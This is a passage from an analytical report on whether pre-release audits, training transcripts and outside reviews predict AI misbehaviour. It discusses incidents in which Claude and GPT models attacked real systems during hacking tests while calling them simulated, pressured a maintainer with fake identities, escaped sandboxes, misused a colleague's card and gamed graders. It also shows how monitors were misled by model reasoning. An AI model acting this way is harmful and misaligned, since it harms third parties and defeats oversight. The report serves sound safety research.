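Another experiment changed the training in the opposite direction. Anthropic has built alignment environments, which reward a model for respecting limits. For example, the company may make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then reward the model only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle.

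Anthropic compared two models trained from the same checkpoint, which was taken midway through the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5. One was the released version, and the other was trained on more alignment environments. Anthropic tested both models and the checkpoint for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence or rules in whatever way lets it continue with its task. The test had 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times, and another model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

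| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Version with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than one between unrelated models, because the two versions share most of their training history. But the alignment environments may not explain the whole difference. Mythos 5 also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which could have made it less willing to stop and check with the user. Some test scenarios may also resemble the alignment environments, so the improvement could be smaller in other situations.

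The result also shows why a test of an early checkpoint may predict later behaviour poorly. The shared checkpoint scored 5.2, but its two successors improved by very different amounts. An auditor would have needed to know what training came next and how much it would help. Anthropic had all the records and still misjudged this when it chose which version to release.

### Training and test results in five models

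Anthropic also checked whether models that showed more biased reasoning during training showed more of it in later tests. It used language models to search the training transcripts for cases in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned towards a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. It reported how common these cases were early, midway and late in reinforcement learning, and scored the finished models on the same 12 scenarios.

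| Model | Flagged early | Flagged midway | Flagged late | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% | about 5–6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.6 |

The percentages are shares of all training episodes, and a higher test score means more biased reasoning.

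The late rates are all between 2.0% and 2.7%, while the test scores differ by a factor of three or more. The rank correlation between late rate and test score is −0.2, so the late rate would have been useless for ranking these models. The early rate has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the test scores. But with only five models, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about one time in six, and nobody had chosen the early rate as the predictor in advance.

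Opus 5's mean test score also fell within a single training run, from 4.4 early on to 1.9 midway and 1.7 late, but the share of flagged episodes hardly changed. Anthropic concludes that it is unclear how closely the mild biased reasoning seen in training relates to the severe kind in the Mythos 5 incident.

One reason for the mismatch may be that the models trained on different mixes of environments. The rate depends on how often tasks give a model an incentive to misbehave and how often it then does so, as with the coding agents that Lim and Neo audited.

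Suppose 10% of model A's training tasks tempt it to misbehave, and it misbehaves in 25% of those. For model B, the figures are 50% and 5%. Both models would have 2.5% of their training tasks flagged, but in a test where every scenario is tempting, A would misbehave five times as often as B. Developers could avoid this problem by running checkpoints of different models on the same training environments.

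The overall rate also combines very different faults. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for a violation. In another 18.6% it invented an excuse to give up. Only 0.5% involved a claim that the situation was not real, which is how Mythos 5 justified its actions in the incident.

A narrower measure, taken late in training, did not predict which of two models would behave worse in simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic counted how often models in certain computer-use tasks took reckless, dishonest or risky actions and justified them by saying that the website or program was simulated. Late in training, this happened in 0.14% of episodes for Mythos 5 and 0.21% for Opus 5, but in the hacking exercises Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and Opus 5 in 31%. Early in training, Mythos 5's rate was 0.65%, far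 above the late rates of all the models compared, but Anthropic gave no early rate for the others, so this may not have been unusual.

These results are evidence against simple forecasts from training transcripts, but they don't show how accurate such forecasts would be in real use. Anthropic wrote the 12 scenarios after the incident and chose ones that produced biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models. In the hacking exercises, an automated auditor tried to make the models misbehave, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. A model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct in these tests, but Mythos 5 was wrong when it concluded this in the real incident.

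### Explaining a failure and forecasting one

After an incident, investigators know which behaviour to look for and can usually find some trace of it in a large set of training records. A forecaster has to decide beforehand which of many minor faults will become serious. Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning across training runs until it investigated the incidents, and even with complete records it could not find a single root cause.

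Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how many possible warnings a forecaster would face. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across the model's training and used language models to summarise them and rate how concerning they were. It found that the model exploited leaked answers, invented missing information, retried failed actions many times and argued its way around explicit constraints. Arguing around constraints is a form of biased reasoning, but it takes up one line of the card, in a list of habits also seen in earlier models.

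Most notably, the model tried to guess how a grader would judge its work. In about 0.1% of episodes, it considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Sometimes it gave an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong.

Anthropic considered this trend concerning but found no matching increase in bad behaviour. Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did. The trend may have been a false alarm, or the tests may have missed the relevant behaviour. No test looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model behaves however it predicts training will reward, according to Mythos Preview's review of a draft of the assessment.

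OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about graders without special prompting. If a sign appears in most models, an auditor can't predict from it alone which of them will misbehave. The auditor would need to know how often it appears, in what kinds of task, and how often models with similar rates later misbehaved.

Explanations are more convincing when a developer changes the suspected cause and the behaviour changes too. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty, so it removed this training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending business, Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misbehaviour, but it was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals. Much else changed between the two models, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of two versions of Mythos 5.

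*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer example. Models that had seen many examples of rejecting false statements also began to reject true ones. They did so less often when the researchers removed some of those examples or added examples of accepting true statements. The researchers argue that many surprising behaviours come from unintended patterns in the training data. If so, an auditor could in principle find these patterns before training, but would still have to recognise which ones mattered.

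Developers sometimes act on warnings in training records before release. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. This was probably a good use of the records, but it can't show whether they predict behaviour after release, because Anthropic never released the model that the discarded training would have led to.

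### Forecasts made before training

Academic researchers have begun to test such forecasts directly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular fault, such as sycophancy or deception. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults.

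Chen and colleagues measured each fault using 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They asked every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. They counted an increase in misaligned answers only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless training data typically caused in the same model.

In the paper's best method, a language model samples and searches the dataset and writes a report on any harmful patterns. Another step scores how strongly the data pushes the target model towards each fault, and uses the highest score to measure how broadly harmful the data is. A simple statistical model then combines these scores with how often each fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model chose misaligned answers before training.

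Chen and colleagues held out some datasets and the five most capable models, then tested the method on 426 cases involving both. The area under the curve was 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Leading language models that simply read examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

The method's Brier score was 0.134. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the fault emerged and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The fault emerged in about 22% of cases, and always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17, so the method was clearly useful but far from precise.

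The dataset was more informative than the model about behaviour after training. On their own, the target model's misaligned answers before training predicted later behaviour worse than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.41. Chen and colleagues' method also beat forecasts by language models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data. This suggests that access to training data could be valuable even without access to weights.

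However, the benchmark is much simpler than a real training run. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues had designed many of the datasets to cause misalignment. The multiple-choice answers may also predict open-ended behaviour poorly. When the researchers used their method to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. But in Petri's simulated conversations, the benefit for GPT-4.1 was too small to distinguish from chance.

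Ye and colleagues used automated searches to produce 6,575 datasets that look harmless but have unexpected effects. The datasets cover eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. The searches favoured data that looked ordinary but changed the model's behaviour in ways that language models predicted wrongly.

In a study by Ye and colleagues, machine learning researchers correctly predicted an effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, on 64 datasets that varied in how surprising they were. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. People who inspect training data may therefore miss side effects that an automated reader would catch. Accuracy could be quite different on ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues deliberately looked for surprising cases.

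The language model's 86% does not necessarily conflict with the poor results in Chen and colleagues' study, because the tasks differ. Ye and colleagues asked about datasets that did have an effect. In most of Chen and colleagues' cases the fault did not emerge, so forecasters had to judge whether there would be any effect in a particular model, as auditors usually must.

Other researchers combine training data with white-box access. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) runs the model on a dataset before training on it, summarises the activations, and adds this summary to the model's activations while it answers test questions. Any change in its answers is a forecast of what training would do. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for concepts inside the model that distinguish the answers a dataset rewards from those it does not, then trains the model and checks whether it learns the corresponding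 behaviour.

These methods could show whether white-box access improves a forecast based on training data alone. Chen and colleagues could not make this comparison across their benchmark because many of the models they tested are proprietary and their activations were unavailable.

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than fine-tuning on fixed examples. An auditor can read fixed examples before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes new transcripts as it learns, and its early successes affect what it tries next. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, is studying whether very small probabilities of cheating can be an early sign that a model is likely to learn to cheat. In a run of 10 million attempts, a model with a one in 10 billion chance of cheating per attempt will probably never cheat and so never earn a reward for it.

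That calculation assumes the probability stays the same throughout the run, but training on other tasks could raise it. Such a small probability is also hard to estimate. A model can write the same cheat in many ways, so a search that finds only some of them will underestimate the risk.

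## Incidents that audits before release did not foresee

Developers have almost every kind of access to their own models, but the models still sometimes surprise them. In the best-documented cases, deeper access would probably not have prevented the surprise. Either nobody had tested the conditions that led to the failure, or the developer saw a weak warning and discounted it. Access was more useful afterwards, when investigators knew what to look for.

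### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what its checks had indicated beforehand:

| Check before release | Result |
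|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem |

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

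The user trial failed because it measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and people may rate a flattering answer highly. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so the trial partly tested whether the model had learned to earn good ratings. Distribution shift does not easily explain the failure, because the trial involved real users in ordinary conversations.

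OpenAI knew about this new reward, and some of its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But their work was not yet part of the release process, and each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. Testing for sycophancy would have required only black-box access.

The experts were right to be uneasy, but we cannot tell whether expert unease is a reliable warning, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

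### Four incidents during Anthropic's tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

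One outside partner had built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard for these tests, Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its released models.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used leaked credentials to enter a company's database | Simulated |
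| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

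The incidents occurred during exercises that Anthropic runs before release, so they are not examples of behaviour after release. But they involved real systems and real victims, which makes them a better criterion than another simulation. They test whether Anthropic's alignment audits, which look for unwanted behaviour, could predict what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation with real consequences.

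### What the earlier audits had found

Anthropic concedes that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had found milder forms of the same two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness (which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task). For example, Claude Fable 5 had persuaded itself to fix prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials.

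The audits had therefore identified the right kinds of fault but not how serious they could become. Their overall rating of Mythos 5 was less informative. In the model's system card, Anthropic rated its behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Both findings could be correct, because two models can behave similarly on average across many situations and still differ greatly in one of them.

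Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Some of these conditions arose by accident, as when the target machine in one exercise shut down automatically after 24 hours and the model in another broke its own target. The runs were also long, with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, runs with thousands of turns and settings with several agents to its audits.

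An earlier UK AISI analysis found that every model it covered sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. This was a reason to expect rule-breaking in such tests, but it did not indicate which model would break the rules most seriously or that there would be real victims.

### A choice between two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included early alignment environments, the training tasks that reward a model for respecting limits. The second left out those environments and added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

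Version two did slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between past runs, and the results were still comparable to Mythos Preview's. Employees found version two much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the alignment environments made models lazy. Anthropic released version two, but now believes that leaving out the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

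The tests had pointed in the right direction, but not clearly enough to outweigh the difference in usability. Small differences take a lot of testing to confirm. If one version misbehaves in 4% of test conversations and the other in 5%, a developer would need about 6,700 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

More testing would have helped if the variation came from the tests. But if it came from training, two models trained in the same way could differ by chance, as the image classifiers studied by D'Amour and colleagues did. More testing could then show which model was safer without showing whether the alignment environments were responsible. Still, a developer choosing between two finished models mainly needs to know which one is safer.

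### What access revealed afterwards

Access to the chain of thought initially made the incidents look less worrying. The models often wrote that the internet they had reached was simulated, so Anthropic's first account treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

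The same thing happened with one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that nothing was real, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted.

In the case of the internal research model, by contrast, reasoning helped the monitor, which flagged the incident only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. An auditor could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate any large difference in the results.

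Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was on the real internet by showing each result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence in only three results, or about 1%. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

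This gap is good evidence that the context affected the model's judgement, but it exaggerates the effect because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result was real, and the model had no such prompt during the incident. The gap also does not show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Resampling gave more direct evidence about what would have changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic edited the transcript at several points and let Mythos 5 continue:

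| Edit to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the target was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | Never went ahead by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| Added a reminder of the permitted scope just before the action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
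| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

The last two results suggest why a short test may poorly predict how a model behaves in a long run. If an instruction loses much of its effect within three turns, a model that follows it in a short test may stop following it many hours into a difficult task.

The other models responded to different evidence. For Opus 4.7, further signs that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced how often it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%. A more forceful note from the operator reduced this to zero. Opus 4.7 was already treating the company as real, but it was also treating its own access as permitted.

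Resampling also showed how little one can infer from a single outcome. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

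The evidence from activations was weaker. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in plain language to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. But the descriptions can include invented details, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for an environment that really was simulated, so it is hard to know how often the tool was wrong in those 44 cases.

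A second tool checked sentences that called the environment simulated and found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of the positions checked, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

The most informative methods here required full transcripts, raw reasoning and the ability to rerun the model from an edited record, but not access to weights or activations. Ordinary users don't have the access these methods require. An outside auditor with it could repeat most of the investigation, but before the incidents would not have known which situation to create or which of the model's many decisions to examine.

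### Rebuilding the incidents as tests

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to see whether other models would behave the same way. One scenario was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Another gave models programming and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. An automated auditor like Petri ran both scenarios.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
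|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 did badly on both tests, which supports Anthropic's view that it was unusually misaligned. Across the eight models, however, the rank correlation between the two columns is zero, even though the same company built both scenarios in response to the same incidents. This is too small a sample for a precise estimate, but a good result on one test gives little assurance about the other.

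Results from the hacking exercise also do not identify the models that caused real incidents. Opus 4.7 had one of the lowest rates in the exercise, yet it attacked a real company in four runs. This mismatch may partly reflect how often each model was given an exercise that accidentally had internet access.

Anthropic has doubts about the absolute rates too, both because the auditor tries to make models misbehave and because, in every harmful run, the model treated some part of the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

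Everything in these tests was simulated, so the models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct. A model could therefore score badly because it recognises simulations and acts less carefully in them, even if it would be careful with real systems. It could also score well because it suspects that its alignment is being tested and behaves cautiously. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to take severe actions when they did, which is some evidence of real improvement.

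Rerunning the original transcripts with newer models also gave mixed results. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never from the point where the internal research model had begun attacking unrelated systems. An auditor who had tried only one of these transcripts would have wrongly predicted how Opus 5 would behave on the other.

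### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of these runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

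Unlike most incident reports, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). A forecast for Mythos 5 based on the 82% from Anthropic's simulated exercise would have been about four times the observed rate. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed and Anthropic counted only severely harmful actions.

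The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. This is a small real example of misbehaviour spreading through shared material, which an audit of a single isolated agent would miss.

UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up contributed to the incident. Some prompts were misconfigured, which made the task appear impossible within the intended scope. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still took unsanctioned actions.

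UK AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. In one experiment, UK AISI edited the summary that Mythos 5 had written of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. UK AISI then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But it continued attacking in every rerun, even with all 16 edits. When UK AISI also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

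OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This is a strong reason for auditors not to rely on interviews. Asking a model whether an action would be harmful is easy and requires only black-box access, but these models' answers predicted their behavior poorly.

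The remaining model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks for UK AISI to analyse, perhaps partly because it more often considered that it was in an alignment test. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have been enough to catch the attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a monitor that searched only for such reasoning would have missed the rest.

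Anthropic found a larger difference between models than UK AISI did. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the models from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0–13% of the time. UK AISI's experiment started when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Some models may continue an attack they would not have started, so the different starting points could explain part of the disagreement.

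### Similar behaviour in ordinary tasks

Most of these incidents arose in hacking exercises, where the developer or evaluator had asked the model to attack something. But Anthropic found reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes that the model excused because the setting was simulated. Most of these actions occurred in tasks that used imitation websites and applications. In some tasks, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried other ways to finish, such as guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords or making up data.

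In one task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket but found no credit card of its own. It recognised that using a colleague's card might be financial misuse, but used it anyway because it was in a sandbox. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks.

These cases are less severe than the attacks, but they may be more relevant to ordinary use. Few customers will give an agent an impossible hacking exercise, but an agent that fills in forms or collects information for them will often meet restrictions on websites. All six models that Anthropic measured on such tasks sometimes behaved this way, Mythos 5 more often than most.

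### A record made up of failures

Incidents become known because something went wrong and somebody noticed, so they can prove that an audit missed a failure but not how often audits are wrong.

Suppose auditors clear 40 models and two of them later cause serious incidents. Someone who reads only the incident reports sees two failed audits and no successful ones, although 38 of the 40 all-clears were correct. But an auditor who cleared the same 40 models without testing them would also have been right about 38. To measure predictive validity, researchers would also need to know which models the auditors warned about and how those models behaved.

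Even a very large search may not give a useful incident rate. After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity, which suggests there were few such incidents. But dividing the seven runs involved by 481 million would be misleading, because in most of the transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack a real system.

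Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate safeguard in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how the models behave without safeguards than of how customers' products behave.

The incidents had different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping them. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet, and UK AISI had allowed access on purpose. Martin identifies the lack of monitoring as the common failure. Better monitoring could have stopped many of the actions, but it would not have made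 any audit more predictive.

An incident involving one kind of misbehavior does not refute an audit's finding that a model showed no sign of another kind. For example, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share this tendency. Opus 4.7's attack on a real company does not contradict that result, because the model was trying to complete its task, not sabotage it. Calling the result a successful prediction would still require checking how Opus 4.7 behaved in similar work after release.

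## What outside reviewers with employee-level access have found

Anthropic investigated most of the Claude incidents itself, so outsiders had to rely on its account. Reviewers working inside a company could check such accounts and perhaps warn of the next failure. So far, outside reviewers with deep access have revealed more about how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating than about how its models will behave after release. Their main published conclusions do not include a forecast of model behaviour precise enough to score for accuracy.

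The outside reviewers' conclusions are mostly expert judgement. An experienced reviewer can combine test results, interviews and internal documents, and can follow up on odd answers. But another reviewer might weigh the same evidence differently, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell who is right.

### What reviewers can see and publish

The six METR staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers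 who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

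OpenAI's four assessors, announced in November, are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay would weaken a forecast, because readers could not tell whether a prediction published after a model's release was made in hindsight.

METR produced its main 2026 reviews outside the new arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much more information.

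| METR's review | What METR could use | What the companies could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models from four developers, with raw chains of thought; private information about capabilities, use and monitoring | Any non-public information; a company could also withdraw silently |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review or any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing |
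| Research acceleration, November | Internal benchmark scores, training metrics, surveys and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information; Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Rogue agents inside four companies

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

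According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, the evidence included 44 documented incidents of misalignment. As with the Claude incidents, this count alone does not give a rate. The summary also reports that cheating accounted for 16% of successes on hard tasks and that monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. METR left out indirect ways agents might undermine human control.

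The pilot does not show how much the private access added, because METR also drew on public models, developers' own publications and other research. Access also had a drawback. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

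Faster research makes audits go out of date sooner, because each model's successor arrives sooner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered research speed as well as misalignment. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

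METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

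This is the clearest case in which access changed a public conclusion. The useful access was to an unredacted document and internal data. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models for this assessment.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and its team did not all agree on the estimate. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

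*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were included. Adding them therefore moved the estimate by less than its margin of error, but made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived. A team with slightly less access, or with more, might reach a different conclusion.

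METR had raised the issue in May, when it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised the report for relying on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence, and for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR did not predict such acceleration, and thezvi notes that its team had not expected it, so access seems to have changed the reviewers' minds as well as the public's.

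The new view gained some support on 10 November, when Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But this is not an independent check, because Anthropic had seen the same internal data as METR and based the announcement on what it expected from future models.

### Verdicts on misalignment

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

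Such conclusions are hard to judge. In March, METR similarly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but warned that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. An early version of that model had broken into a real organisation's system in January, and nobody found out until August. The warning was correct but too general to help anyone find the break-in. The incident doesn't refute the "very low" rating, because that rating concerned catastrophes.

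METR contributed indirectly to the discovery. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed them while assembling material to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review can therefore uncover evidence before the reviewers read anything.

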